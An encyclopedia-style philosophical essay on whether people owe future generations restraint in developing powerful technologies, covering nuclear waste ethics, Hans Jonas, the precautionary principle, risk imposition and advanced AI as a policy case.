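# Do We Owe It to Future Generations to Hold Back Powerful Technologies?

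## The question and the ideas it depends on

Technological restraint means slowing a technology down, setting conditions on it, pausing it or giving it up. Since the 1970s, philosophers, lawyers and policymakers have debated whether people now alive owe restraint to future generations, meaning people not yet born. The debate is mostly about transformative technologies, which could change the conditions of life for whole populations and later generations, for better or worse. The main example was nuclear power at first and is now advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

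The problem arises in a fairly constant way. A few people are able to develop a technology, and they and their customers get the benefits early, while some of the risk falls on others, who usually have no choice about it. Ryberg points out in *Future Generations* that even a technology meant for an immediate purpose can have consequences far into the future. In *Risk*, Shrader-Frechette (1998) contrasts the danger from a liquefied gas terminal, which the neighbours mostly get whether they want it or not, with the danger from a fatty diet, which people more or less choose. People who are promised benefits may also have no say. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a study of essays from the American AI industry, found that the populations whom the essays present as the great beneficiaries of advanced AI had no role in shaping its development.

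People who build powerful technologies may have duties of their own. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) argues that technologists take on special responsibilities because they take part in a common human practice and benefit from it. But a responsibility can exist even if no one is able to demand that it be met.

### What developers owe, to whom, and who may enforce it

*Future generations, obligations to* (De-Shalit, 1998) sets out three positions on what we owe to people not yet born. The first is that morality does not apply, because future people stand in no reciprocal relationship with us. The second is that helping them is praiseworthy but optional. The third is that justice requires us to respect their interests. A developer who ignores future people does nothing wrong on the first view, is ungenerous on the second and acts unjustly on the third.

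Whether a developer has a duty to hold back a technology is a separate question from whom the duty is owed to. Darwall (2013), in *Bipolar Obligation*, explains the difference with a promise. If Ann promises Ben a lift and fails to turn up, she has done something wrong, and she has also wronged Ben. He can insist on the lift beforehand, release her from the promise, ask for an apology or forgive her, but a bystander can do none of this. Darwall suggests that other duties, such as a duty not to foul the environment or wantonly destroy beauty, might be owed to no one. Launching a reckless technology could therefore be wrong without wronging any particular future person.

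The answer affects who may enforce the duty. On Darwall's account, any member of the moral community may, as its representative, hold a wrongdoer to account, but only the person owed the duty may also demand its performance as their due. If this is right, people alive today can blame a developer for endangering their great-grandchildren, but it is much less clear that they could let the developer off on the great-grandchildren's behalf. Gilbert goes further in *Rights and Demands*, arguing that my duty to you just is the counterpart of your standing to demand the action from me. Her view fits promises well but is hard to apply to duties owed to people who cannot yet demand anything.

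Having interests that count is also different from having a right to refuse. *Rights* (2005), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a spouse's winning lottery ticket. You may care a great deal whether the lottery pays out, but you have no right that it pay your spouse. Two terms from the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) describe what is missing. A claim is a right that corresponds to someone else's duty to you. A power is the ability to change such duties, for example by giving consent. A homeowner has both, because other people have a duty to stay out and the homeowner can lift that duty by inviting them in. A right to refuse a technology would also combine a claim and a power. Without that right, a person's interests still count, but larger benefits may outweigh them.

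Standing comes in several kinds as well. Moral standing to constrain is a person's entitlement to demand that a developer stop or meet conditions. Political standing is a share in making the rules, such as a vote for the legislators who regulate the developer. Legal standing is the right to bring a case before a court, usually by showing an injury that the court can remedy. A person can have one kind without another. For example, a woman who lives just across the border from a dangerous plant may have moral standing to object but no vote in the country that licenses it. Future generations cannot vote, and they can come before a court only through living people who sue on their behalf. Gardiner (2022), in *On the Scope of Institutions for Future Generations*, describes a serious "governance gap" around concern for them. *Governing the Rule Space* (2026) asks whether courts can enforce the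 rights of people who do not yet exist, or whether those people will have rights only to the resources that remain in their own time. If the second is true, a present-day developer would face little legal risk from them.

### Children, near descendants and remote descendants

The term "future generations" is often used for both children alive today and people not yet born, though their positions are very different. Living children are not future generations in the strict sense. They have interests now and parents who can speak for them, and most of them will vote. Crooked Timber's *“Future generations” are already here* (2012) shows how policy can go wrong when it overlooks this. Some economists apply pure time preference, which gives less weight to a benefit or harm only because it comes later. At a rate of 3 percent a year, with 25 years between generations, a planner who weighs lifetime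 welfare this way values people aged 50 or more twice as highly as their children and four times as highly as their grandchildren, although all three generations may be alive at once.

Near descendants are people not yet born whose lives will overlap with some of ours, and remote descendants are those whose lives will overlap with none of ours. Obligations between contemporaries commonly grow out of exchange, agreement or bargaining. We can do none of these with remote descendants, and we can do them with near descendants only after they are born, which is too late for decisions made before then.

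Reciprocity most plainly fails between generations. The political philosopher John Rawls wrote in 1971, "We can do something for posterity but it can do nothing for us" (quoted in Brandstedt 2015, *The Circumstances of Intergenerational Justice*). There is some exchange with near descendants, since people born ten years from now may one day pay for the pensions of today's engineers, but they cannot make those payments conditional on what the engineers do this year. There is no direct exchange with remote descendants, though some philosophers defend indirect reciprocity, in which each generation repays its predecessors by giving to its successors. Gentile (2026), in *Justice Across Generations*, finds the relation between reciprocity and justice across generations more contested than people commonly assume.

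Future people cannot give or withhold consent because they do not yet exist. A parent can accept a medical risk for a living child, but nobody can do this for a particular person who will be born in 2150, since nobody can yet say who that person will be. Future people cannot bargain with us either, because each party to a bargain needs something to withhold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* describes a permanent asymmetry of power: the living can reduce later people's options, or prevent them from existing at all, while remote future people cannot affect the well-being of those now alive. Clayton Hubin, in *Justice and Future Generations*, therefore found it hard to see how such people could acquire a claim against us in any of the ordinary ways.

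How much this matters depends on what justice is for. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that rules of justice are useful only under conditions such as moderate scarcity and rough equality of power. If he was right, justice does not extend to people who are wholly in our power. The political philosopher Brian Barry replied in 1978 with the case of Red Cloud, a Sioux chief who asked for justice from white Americans. A follower of Hume would have to tell Red Cloud that he was mistaken, because the rifle is superior to the bow and arrow. Barry thought this absurd, and it is hard to disagree. Great inequality of power seems to be a reason to want justice more. Barry's reply removes weakness alone as a reason to exclude future people from justice, but it leaves open what justice requires across generations.

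Rawls had trouble building the positive theory. He imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing their own place in it, including which generation they belong to. Even then, they have no self-interested reason to save for their successors, because they can't change whether earlier generations saved. Rawls first added an assumption that they care about their offspring. Barry objected that justice would then extend only as far as people's caring does. Rawls later required the choosers to pick a savings principle that they would want all previous generations to have followed. Brandstedt considers that version too remote from what motivates people, and proposes treating justice as the solution to a practical problem that changes with the human situation.

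Another objection is that people who do not exist yet cannot have anything now, including rights. The usual answer, given in the encyclopedia's entry on intergenerational justice, accepts this but holds that it doesn't matter, because future people will have rights when they exist, those rights will protect the interests they have then, and acts today can damage those interests. We can also know that they will need food and water without knowing who they will be. This answer fits the interest theory, on which rights protect the holder's interests. It fits badly with the will theory, on which a right gives its holder control over another person's duty, because unborn people control nobody's duties. But the will theory has a similar problem with infants, and most people would sooner give up the theory than deny that infants have a right not to be tortured.

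### Risk imposition and two ways of counting

Imposing a risk means exposing other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. Everyone does this in daily life, and *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) gives the example of a commuter whose brakes might fail. A rule against imposing any risk would forbid ordinary life, and a rule requiring the consent of everyone exposed would give each person a veto. But imposing some risks is plainly wrong even when no harm results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives the example of someone who throws a brick off a tall building without checking whether anyone is below.

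When a risk extends to whole populations and later centuries, a judgement about it also depends on who counts. Under a person-affecting view, outcomes matter only through how they affect particular people. The narrow form of this view includes only people who already exist, while wider forms include those who will exist. The wider forms run into the non-identity problem, which is that a policy that changes who is born seems to harm none of the people it leaves badly off, because they would not otherwise have existed. The total view avoids this problem by defining the best outcome as the one with the greatest sum of well-being across everyone who will ever live, whoever they turn out to be. However, it implies that a happy life that never begins is a loss, even though nobody suffers it.

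### The forms restraint can take

People who argue about restraint often have different things in mind. In rough order of severity, the main forms are:

- Conditions on development or use, such as safety tests, licences and ethical review. Costly conditions can restrain a good deal. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* reports that safety oversight in the United States raised the cost of building nuclear plants tenfold.
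- Steering, which permits work in some directions and discourages it in others.
- Slowing, which lets the work go on at a lower pace.
- A pause, either for a fixed time or until the developer meets some test of safety.
- Non-deployment, where the developer completes the technology but keeps it out of use.
- Abandonment, where a developer or a state gives up a project of its own.
- A permanent ban, which binds everyone it covers.

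A single policy can combine these forms. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes an international regime that would forbid training AI systems with more than a set amount of computing power but let people keep using existing systems. Barnett also notes that governments would need largely the same monitoring to slow or steer AI development as to halt it.

Writers disagree about whether the severe forms can last. Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, argues in *The Futility of Prohibition* that bans in effect only postpone a technology, because what one country forbids will thrive in another. Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), offers evidence against such a general claim. States undertook or considered between about 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb of 10 gigatons, about 670,000 times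 the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, was never built. Maas adds that people underestimate how often restraint has worked because weapons nobody built tend to survive only as footnotes. But some of those projects ended over cost or bureaucratic quarrels, which had little to do with conscience. Even if Kelly is right, postponing a technology is useful when the extra time makes it safer.

### An invented case

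Suppose a developer has a technology ready to launch. Launching it now has a 2 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, and launching it in ten years has a 1 percent chance. Suppose also that the technology will bring large benefits if it does not kill everyone, that no rival will launch first, and that the population will still be 8 billion in ten years. Real estimates of such risks are less precise than the ones in this example.

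Risk analysts commonly measure a danger by its expected deaths, the probability of the accident multiplied by the number of people it would kill. Launching now gives 2 percent of 8 billion, or 160 million expected deaths. Waiting gives 80 million. By this measure, a 2 percent chance of killing everyone is as bad as the certain death of 160 million people, even though billions would survive the latter. The measure also omits everyone who would have been born later. Launching now or later carries an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

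The delay also changes who faces the danger. Some of the 8 billion will die of other causes during the ten years and never see the benefits. Children born in the meantime will face the 1 percent risk, though a launch today would not endanger them. If either launch goes wrong, it will prevent remote descendants from existing rather than kill them. A narrow person-affecting view counts only the prospects of people alive today. The total view also counts the well-being of everyone who might come after them, possibly a far larger number.

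This arithmetic leaves open who may make the developer wait. It might be any one of the 8 billion people now alive, a majority of them, or a court that acts for people not yet born. A patient whose illness the technology could cure may instead demand that the developer launch today.

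## Nuclear power, Hans Jonas and the duty of precaution, from 1971

Philosophers wrote about posterity long before the first nuclear reactor, but mostly about general questions, such as how much to save or how many children to have. Nuclear waste gave them a specific decision to consider. In *Environmental Ethics*, Ernest Partridge lists present choices that will burden people who have no say in them, and he starts with large-scale nuclear fission because it leaves behind highly toxic material.

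Cochran and Bodde (1983) explain in *Conflicting Views on a Neutrality Criterion for Radioactive Waste Management* that for several hundred years most of the danger from spent fuel comes from fission products, the fragments of split atoms, which give off intense radiation. After about 600 years their radioactivity has fallen to a millionth of its original level. From then on the main hazard is the actinides, heavy elements such as plutonium, which radiate less intensely but are highly toxic and decay far more slowly. By the early 1980s the United States had been producing high-level waste for nearly forty years without permanently disposing of any. About 6,000 tonnes of spent fuel from power stations were in temporary storage at the end of 1979, and Cochran and Bodde expected 64,000 tonnes by 1995.

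The people who used the electricity would be dead for nearly all of the time that the waste stayed dangerous. Many of the planned reactors had not been built yet, so anyone who could show that the waste wronged later people would have an argument against building them. To show this, they first had to explain why we owe later people anything.

### Savings, interests and needy strangers

The best-known theory of justice between generations at the time was in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls imagined people choosing principles in an "original position", where they are all contemporaries but don't know their own place or generation. Clayton Hubin, in *Justice and Future Generations*, thought it somewhat arbitrary to limit the choosers to contemporaries, since a meeting of everyone now alive is already a fantasy. He thought a single chooser under suitable constraints would guide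 our intuitions better.

Rawls's choosers settle on a just savings principle, which fixes the share of its output that each generation must set aside for later ones. Picchio (2024), in *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth*, divides it into two stages. Until just institutions are secure, each generation saves at a rate that rises with its wealth, because saving is a heavier burden for the poor. After that, the required net saving falls to zero, and each generation need only maintain those institutions and the wealth they depend on. The principle also forbids a society to help its own poorest members by using up what later generations need for just institutions.

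The first generation to save is a problem for this theory, because it makes the sacrifice and inherits nothing. Picchio illustrates this with invented levels of wealth. If nobody saves, every generation lives at level 2. If everybody saves, the first generation lives at level 1, the next at level 3 and all later ones at level 5. Maximin is the rule of choosing the option with the best worst outcome. Someone who follows it would refuse to save, because the worst outcome is level 1 with saving and level 2 without it.

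Picchio replies that maximin is inappropriate here. Rawls had given three conditions that together make it reasonable: nobody can estimate the probabilities, there is little to gain above what maximin guarantees, and some options could have a result that one can hardly accept. Saving could bring large gains, and its worst result is a generation somewhat poorer than it might have been. Picchio therefore thinks the choosers would aim for the best possible outcome, and save. His argument depends heavily on how poor people are at level 1, which he can treat as bearable because he expects Rawls's principle to require little of early generations.

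Even if this works, the savings principle does not help much with nuclear waste. It concerns how much capital a generation hands on, and a generation could hand on plenty of capital along with a leaking waste store. One could stretch the duty to preserve just institutions to rule out hazards grave enough to wreck them, but it would still not cover a leak that gives cancer to a few hundred villagers in the year 9000.

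Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, offered an argument closer to the case of buried waste in his 1974 essay "The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations". Like later defenders of the interest theory, he based future people's rights on the interests that they will have and that we can affect now. He thought we are troubled less by their distance in time than by not knowing who they will be. But he argued that if we can tell that some shadowy forms in the distance are human beings, we have a duty not to throw bombs towards them, even if we do not know who or how many they are. The law already allows a similar claim when somebody's negligence injures a child in the womb, since the child can sue after birth through a representative. Buried waste could likewise harm people born after the careless act, who would then have a claim.

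On Feinberg's account, these rights depend on the person's actually coming to exist, and nobody has a right to be brought into existence. If everyone alive freely agreed to have no more children, he says, the end of the species would be a tragedy but would violate no one's rights. Oddly, this means that a technology that poisoned our descendants would violate their rights, but one that prevented us from having any descendants would not. Tiarsmith (2013), in *On the Outcry of Mute Things*, a dissertation on the philosopher Hans Jonas, finds the same problem in Rawls, whose account implies that we fail in our duty if we leave later people a depleted world but escape the duty if we deplete the world so badly that no later people can live.

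Gregory Kavka's essay "The Futurity Problem" appeared in 1978, and the University of Notre Dame's *Gregory Kavka “The Futurity Problem”* reprints long excerpts from it. Kavka did not try to prove that we must make sacrifices for posterity. He argued that *if* we must make them for needy strangers alive today, then we must make them for needy strangers in the future too. He considered three reasons for treating future strangers differently:

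- They live at another time. Kavka agrees that we may give less weight to the wishes of the dead, because most of those wishes concern things nobody can now change and the dead will not experience the result. Neither reason applies to people who are still to come.
- We do not know what they will want. But a young adult doesn't know what she will want at seventy either, and she is still wise to save money and look after her health.
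- They might never exist. Kavka found this the hardest of the three. A poor couple should not deprive the children they have for the sake of children they could decide not to have. If they know that they will have more children anyway, however, they should give those children equal consideration.

The couple's case matters for nuclear waste because planners assumed that people would go on living near it, and no one proposed having fewer descendants to reduce their number. On Kavka's argument, those people's interests count in full.

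Kavka also went further than Feinberg on human extinction. He thought a moral person has reason to want humanity to survive, because future lives would have whatever makes present lives valuable and because our art and science would continue. He compared a generation that stops having children so it can consume freely to a person who chooses a short, intense life over a long, productive one. His point about the value of future lives does not depend on this comparison, which is not very persuasive, because a person who dies young loses the later years and a species can't lose anything in that way.

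### The parcel on the bus

In 1978 Richard and Val Routley, philosophers working in Australia, argued against nuclear power directly from duties to future people. In their paper "Nuclear Energy and Obligations to the Future", they ask the reader to imagine a bus on a very long route. The bus is nearly always overcrowded, passengers get on and off, and the drivers change many times. Early in the journey somebody puts a parcel on board for a distant stop. It holds a toxic and explosive gas in a thin container, and the sender knows the container may well fail on the way. It will certainly fail if the bus runs into trouble or if a passenger tampers with the freight, as has happened on earlier trips. If it fails, some passengers will probably die, and others will suffer injury or disease.

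The argument that the Routleys build on this story has roughly these steps:

1. Sending the parcel is wrong, because the sender exposes other people to grave danger for reasons of his own and without their agreement.
2. A country that develops nuclear power does the same to later people in every respect that matters. Its waste will outlast the government that made it, and the containers must survive earthquakes, wars, neglect and theft.
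3. The fact that the victims live in the future does not make the act acceptable.
4. No competing moral demand is strong enough to excuse it.
5. Therefore, developing nuclear power is morally unacceptable.

Most of the paper defends the third step. It argues that distance in time does not weaken an obligation, just as the sender of the parcel would not be excused by addressing it to a stop further along the road. Uncertainty about the harm is no excuse either. The container could hold, or doctors could learn to cure cancer, but the sender could say the same and we would still blame him for risking other people's lives. The paper also rejects the defence that we do not know who the future people will be or what they will care about. The sender does not know the passengers either, and it is safe to assume that they would not want to breathe poison.

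A more serious defence is that we also pass on benefits. Nuclear power might leave later people a richer and more advanced society, and this could make up for the waste. But the passengers never agreed to the exchange, and the people the gas injures may not be the ones who gain. Cochran also rejected this defence in his half of Cochran and Bodde. He thought a policy that knowingly takes benefits now and leaves the hazards for later is inherently unfair, and that the least unfair policy keeps both within one generation, where the people at risk can at least comment.

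The fourth step concerns two excuses that present nuclear power as necessary. One is that the world's poor need it, and the other is that without it the lights will go out and future generations will inherit a ruined civilisation. The Routleys rejected both, largely because they thought there were other ways to produce energy and relieve poverty.

The defence of the third step holds up well, but the second step is weaker. In the story the container is thin and the sender knows it. Engineers who design waste stores deep in stable rock would say that their containers are nothing like it. If they are right, the waste is more like a well-packed parcel with a very small chance of leaking, and most of us accept many risks of that kind. Also, the passengers in the story would be on the bus with or without the parcel, whereas an energy policy may affect who is born, a difficulty that Derek Parfit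 raised with a nuclear case of his own.

Another reply, which the Routleys' story does not easily accommodate, is that nuclear power also spares later people some harms. A reactor emits very little greenhouse gas. If a country burns coal instead, its descendants will have less nuclear waste but a hotter climate. This differs from the claim about benefits passed on, because it compares one danger to future people with another. The sender in the story would have to say that if he had not sent the gas, he would have sent something worse. Whether that is a good excuse depends on whether he could have sent nothing. For nuclear power, this depends on how far wind, sunlight and lower consumption can replace both coal and uranium, and the answer may have been different in 1978 from what it is today.

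### Weighing two duties

Soon after the Fukushima accident of 2011, the philosopher Behnam Taebi divided what we owe future people in our use of nuclear power into two duties: not to harm them, and to sustain their well-being as far as energy supplies allow, since a generation that uses up uranium leaves less for its successors. Either duty may give way to a weightier one. When the two conflict and other things are equal, Taebi gives priority to not harming, because safety is a more vital interest than cheap energy. The duties also cover very different lengths of time, since we can hardly plan anyone's energy supply more than a hundred years ahead, while our nuclear waste can injure people for many thousands of years.

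The choice between the two depends partly on the type of fuel cycle, meaning what happens to uranium from the mine to final disposal. Taebi compared four types of fuel cycle.

| Fuel cycle | What happens to the fuel | How long the waste needs isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Open | It goes through a reactor once, and all of it becomes waste | About 200,000 years |
| Closed | A plant extracts uranium and plutonium for reuse | About 10,000 years |
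| Partitioning and transmutation | Special reactors also destroy much of what the closed cycle leaves | Several hundred years |
| Breeder | Reactors make more fuel than they use | Very long |

Taebi favoured partitioning and transmutation because it does most to protect people from waste, although the breeder does most for future energy supplies. In 2011 partitioning and transmutation worked only in laboratories and needed decades of expensive development. It would also create new dangers for people alive now, because it begins by separating out plutonium, which can be used in bombs. Taebi accepted these dangers because, he argued, we receive most of the benefits of nuclear power and so should bear most of its burdens.

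This argument is reasonable, but the duty not to harm also gives a reason against it. A nuclear war fought with stolen plutonium would injure later generations too, so the philosopher Axel Gosseries preferred to bury the waste as soon as possible. Taebi also assumed that nuclear power would continue and asked only which kind is best. He did not try to answer the Routleys, who thought that it should not continue at all.

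### How waste rules put numbers on the duty

The nuclear industry accepts in principle that it has a duty to future generations. In 1995 the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted the rule that waste management should not impose "undue burdens" on them. A contributor to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International explained the rule by saying that people now and in the future deserve protection from the waste, and that the generations that profit from nuclear power should provide that protection as far as possible. The contributor was answering a critic who would rather spend the money for underground stores on the world's poor. The contributor objected that one could say the same of every high-tech environmental project, which is true but doesn't show that the critic was wrong about any of them.

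*An Uncomfortable Responsibility* describes why it is hard in practice to make each country and generation look after its own waste, because the industry is now global and fifty years of waste have already accumulated for later generations to manage. The word "undue" also does not specify how much burden is acceptable.

Cochran and Bodde both thought the risk from nuclear waste is acceptable if later people are no worse off than they would have been without the waste, but they disagreed about what this means in practice. Cochran proposed comparing the waste with the ore it came from. Uranium ore is slightly dangerous even in the ground, so the risk from all nuclear operations should be no greater than, or about the same as, the risk from the unmined ore. He imagined instantly turning the waste back into ore and returning it to the same kind of rock, which would leave later people facing exactly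 the risk they would have faced without mining. By a crude measure, the long-lived part of the waste becomes about as toxic as the original ore after 10,000 years, so a waste store would have to perform best in its first 2,000 years or so. The test deliberately ignores the benefits of nuclear power, and its attraction is that nobody has to guess what future people would agree to.

American regulators used a limit on radiation dose instead. In 2001 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set a standard for the planned waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. For 10,000 years, nobody living nearby was to receive more than 15 millirem a year from the site, a little more than a chest X-ray delivers. In 2004 a federal appeals court struck down the 10,000-year cut-off. Congress had told the EPA to follow the advice of the National Academy of Sciences, and the academy had found no scientific reason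 to stop at 10,000 years, because the geology was stable enough to assess for about a million. The court was enforcing Congress's instruction and did not rule that people in the remote future have rights.

The EPA responded in 2005 with a proposal to cover a million years. *The Future Lasts a Long Time* (Healy, 2005) quotes an EPA administrator describing this period as "the next 25,000 generations of Americans". Healy, a sociologist, thought the premise of such a document "wholly absurd". He has a point if the premise involves predicting who will live in Nevada and what they will know about radiation. Predicting how rock and groundwater will behave is also hard, but it is a much more limited task.

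The longer period also came with a weaker limit. The proposal kept 15 millirem for the first 10,000 years and allowed 350 after that. The final rule of 2008 cut the later limit to 100. The EPA set the later limit higher because forecasts become less reliable with time. Taebi found no good moral justification for the difference, and our ignorance does not seem to make a dose of radiation less harmful to the person who receives it. A regulator might answer that a strict limit is useless if no one can show whether a site will meet it. But that uncertainty could equally be a reason to doubt the site, or to prefer waste that decays sooner. President Obama's administration later abandoned the Yucca Mountain plan, which Nevadans had strongly opposed.

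### Jonas and the survival of humanity

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who taught in New York, worried about a larger danger than leaking waste. His book *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* came out in 1979, and in English as *The Imperative of Responsibility* in 1984. Tiarsmith explains that the book starts from the limits of traditional ethics, which dealt with people who share a present, as in the Confucian rule against imposing on others what you do not wish for yourself. Traditional ethics also assumed that there would always be human beings. Jonas thought modern technology had made both assumptions unsafe, because the combined effects of its everyday use might one day end human life.

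He therefore proposed a new imperative, to act so that the effects of what we do are compatible with genuine human life continuing on earth. He specified "genuine" because he did not think it enough for a degraded remnant of humanity to survive. He did not think we owe this duty to particular future people, and he agreed with Feinberg that people who do not exist have no right to be born. The duty is that humanity should continue to exist, and in Darwall's terms, breaching it may wrong no one in particular. This allowed Jonas to condemn voluntary extinction, which Feinberg could only call a tragedy.

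Jonas added two rules for applying the imperative. One is to give the bad forecast priority over the good one when the stakes are this high, which he called a "heuristics of fear". He argued that evolution proceeds by small steps and can tolerate mistakes, while technology takes large steps that we may be unable to reverse. He also argued that technologies gather momentum, so the best time to change course is early, when we know least about where they lead, and that we would be gambling with something irreplaceable.

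The other rule forbids ever staking the whole of humanity. Jonas accepted that people may gamble with what is their own, and that in ordinary life we cannot avoid risking some of other people's interests. He thought a leader may even stake a nation's existence to save it from destruction, but that no one may stake everyone's existence for the sake of an improvement, however large.

In a hypothetical case, launching a technology now has a 2 percent chance of killing everyone, and launching it in ten years has a 1 percent chance. A calculation of expected deaths favours waiting. Jonas's ban forbids both launches if their purpose is to make life better. This is clear but very strict, because many large undertakings carry some tiny chance of general disaster, and the ban applies however small that chance is. A developer could also avoid the ban by claiming that the technology is needed to prevent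 another catastrophe. Whether the ban applied would then depend largely on whether that claim was true and who judged it.

Philosophers have disputed the foundation of Jonas's rules more than the rules themselves. Jonas tried to prove from nature that humanity ought to exist. He argued that living things have purposes, that a world with purposes is better than one without them, and that humans are responsible for this value because they can recognise it. His model of responsibility was a newborn baby, whose mere breathing, he thought, obliges anyone nearby to care for it. The usual objection is that the striving of living things to stay alive does not imply that they ought to exist. The example of the baby shows at most that we must look after people who have already been born.

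Tiarsmith finds Jonas's argument untenable and tries to reach the same conclusion with a different one. He argues that if a moral principle is binding, we cannot be indifferent to whether anyone will be there to follow it, so the principle must include a duty to preserve the conditions it depends on. This seems doubtful for at least some principles, such as a rule against cruelty, which is never broken in a world with nobody in it. Kavka's view that future lives would be good for the people who live them is a more modest reason to want humanity to continue, and it doesn't require a theory of purposes in nature.

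### The precautionary principle and its critics

Nuclear waste is a relatively simple case in one respect, because we know that radiation causes cancer. With many newer technologies, no one knows what harm to look for. In *Future ethics*, Groves, who draws on Jonas, gives the example of a pesticide that passes every safety test of its day. Thirty years later, scientists find that residues have been building up in people and animals far from the farms, and that certain birth defects have become more common. Groves compares this with broken glass left in the undergrowth, a standard example of a wrong to someone not yet born. Everybody knows that broken glass cuts feet, but the pesticide's makers could not have named the harm in advance, let alone its probability, so they can say afterwards that they did everything the knowledge of the time required. He concludes that a duty defined by foreseeable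 violations of rights is not enough, and that we need a responsibility closer to caring for someone, which applies before anything has gone wrong.

The precautionary principle deals with the same problem in law and policy. West German environmental policy contained a version of it in the 1970s, and Jonas's book, which was widely read there, gave it a philosophical defence. The principle reached a global audience in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under Principle 15 of the declaration, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to put off cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage.

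This is a fairly weak rule. It removes one excuse for doing nothing, but it does not specify what governments should do, and it allows them to consider costs. Stronger versions reverse the burden of proof, so that a developer must show that a technology is safe before using it. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and activists issued in 1998, tends toward this approach, and the Maastricht Principles of 2023 on the rights of future generations also contain a burden-of-proof rule.

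The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to the stronger versions of the precautionary principle, notably in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that, taken literally, they forbid every option, including doing nothing. Nuclear power is one of his examples. A government that refuses to license reactors until someone proves them safe will probably burn more fossil fuel, and no one can prove that safe either. Sunstein thought that people miss the contradiction because they focus on the dangers that stand out to them, such as a reactor accident, and overlook those of the alternative. His objection has little force against the Rio version, which demands no proof of safety, but that version settles very few cases.

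In "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner looked for a middle position. He kept strict precaution but limited it to situations that meet Rawls's conditions for maximin, which Picchio uses in the argument about savings. Under Gardiner's principle, we should choose the option with the least bad worst outcome when we have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum, and could not accept the worst outcomes of the other options. He added that the bad outcomes must be realistic. His principle avoids Sunstein's objection in many cases because it applies only where one option has an acceptable worst outcome. If both nuclear power and coal could end in disaster, we have to choose between them in some other way.

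Writers on AI have taken up the same questions. Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, responds to an article by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. The three philosophers begin by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then ask what could save it, whereas most people assume that humanity will survive and then ask how likely a catastrophe is. They describe four ways humanity might be saved and offer a model for calculating the chance that none of them happens. Vredenburgh thinks that starting from the assumption of destruction leads to better-justified probabilities. This approach resembles Jonas's priority for the bad forecast only in its starting point, because Jonas wanted the bad forecast to settle the matter when everything was at stake, while the model produces a probability that someone could still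 weigh against the benefits.

Gardiner's principle may fit AI better in two respects, since estimates of the risk vary widely and extinction is about as unacceptable as an outcome can be. But the principle also requires that we care little about further gains. A healthy person in a rich country might meet that condition, but a patient who hopes AI will find a cure for her disease does not. If the gains are large, Gardiner's conditions are not met. Picchio's conditions for aiming at the best outcome are not met either, because they require that no option can lead to an outcome one can hardly accept. Rawls suggested that the threat of such an outcome might be enough on its own to justify caution. If he was right, the case for restraint does not depend on the benefits being small, but its supporters would have to explain why the patient's death does not count as such an outcome.

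## May a risk be imposed on people who have not agreed to it? 1974 to today

The Routleys thought the sender of the parcel obviously does wrong, because he endangers the passengers without their agreement. But the bus also endangers every pedestrian on its route without their agreement. A theory of imposed risk has to explain why the bus may run but may not carry the parcel.

Two simple rules fail to separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. A ban on every imposed risk would rule out most of ordinary life, including running a bus. A rule that permits any act whose expected benefits exceed its expected harms would allow the bus, but it would also allow much worse things. Suppose a factory can save ten million customers two dollars each by venting a gas that will probably kill one of its neighbours. An analyst who values a life at less than 20 million dollars will approve, even if the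 neighbour has never bought anything from the factory. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* points out that, under this rule, a large enough gain for one person can always justify another person's loss, and it makes no difference whether I take a risk myself or impose it on you.

The probabilities in such calculations are also less certain than they look. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that we hardly ever know them exactly outside textbook cases with dice and coins. For a non-expert, the chance that the experts are wrong may be the larger part of the danger.

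### Nozick on prohibition and compensation

Robert Nozick, an American political philosopher, raised this problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He believed that people have rights over their bodies and property that others may not violate, even for the greater good. He then asked how small a chance of violating someone's rights is itself a violation. Surely it is a violation to play Russian roulette on a stranger but not to drive to work, yet there seems to be no particular probability at which a risk becomes a violation.

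Nozick considered three ways to treat a risky act. We could forbid it, allow it if the actor compensates anyone he harms, or allow it if he compensates everyone he exposes to the risk, including those who are not harmed.

The law on car accidents roughly follows the rule of compensating only the injured. Nozick saw that when an act is frightening, this rule leaves out the fear of people who are never harmed, and he took this as a reason to forbid some acts outright. But he thought that people who impose a ban can owe compensation too. If they stop an epileptic man from driving to protect themselves, they put him at a disadvantage in ordinary life and should compensate him, perhaps by paying for taxis. They owe nothing to someone they stop from playing Russian roulette on strangers. By the same reasoning, a society that holds back a technology might owe something to people who are badly off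 without it, but probably nothing to a firm that only loses an unusual profit.

Compensation works only if somebody can pay and the right person is there to receive it. An example from Hansson shows how easily the second condition fails. A thousand people are exposed to each of three chemicals, and each chemical gives cancer to about five of them. The first causes a liver cancer that is otherwise very rare, so the victims can show the cause. The second raises the number of leukaemia cases from 10 to 15. The harm is visible in the statistics, but no patient can prove that she is one of the five. The third raises the number of lung cancer cases from 100 to 105, which looks like chance, so people may never learn that the chemical had any victims.

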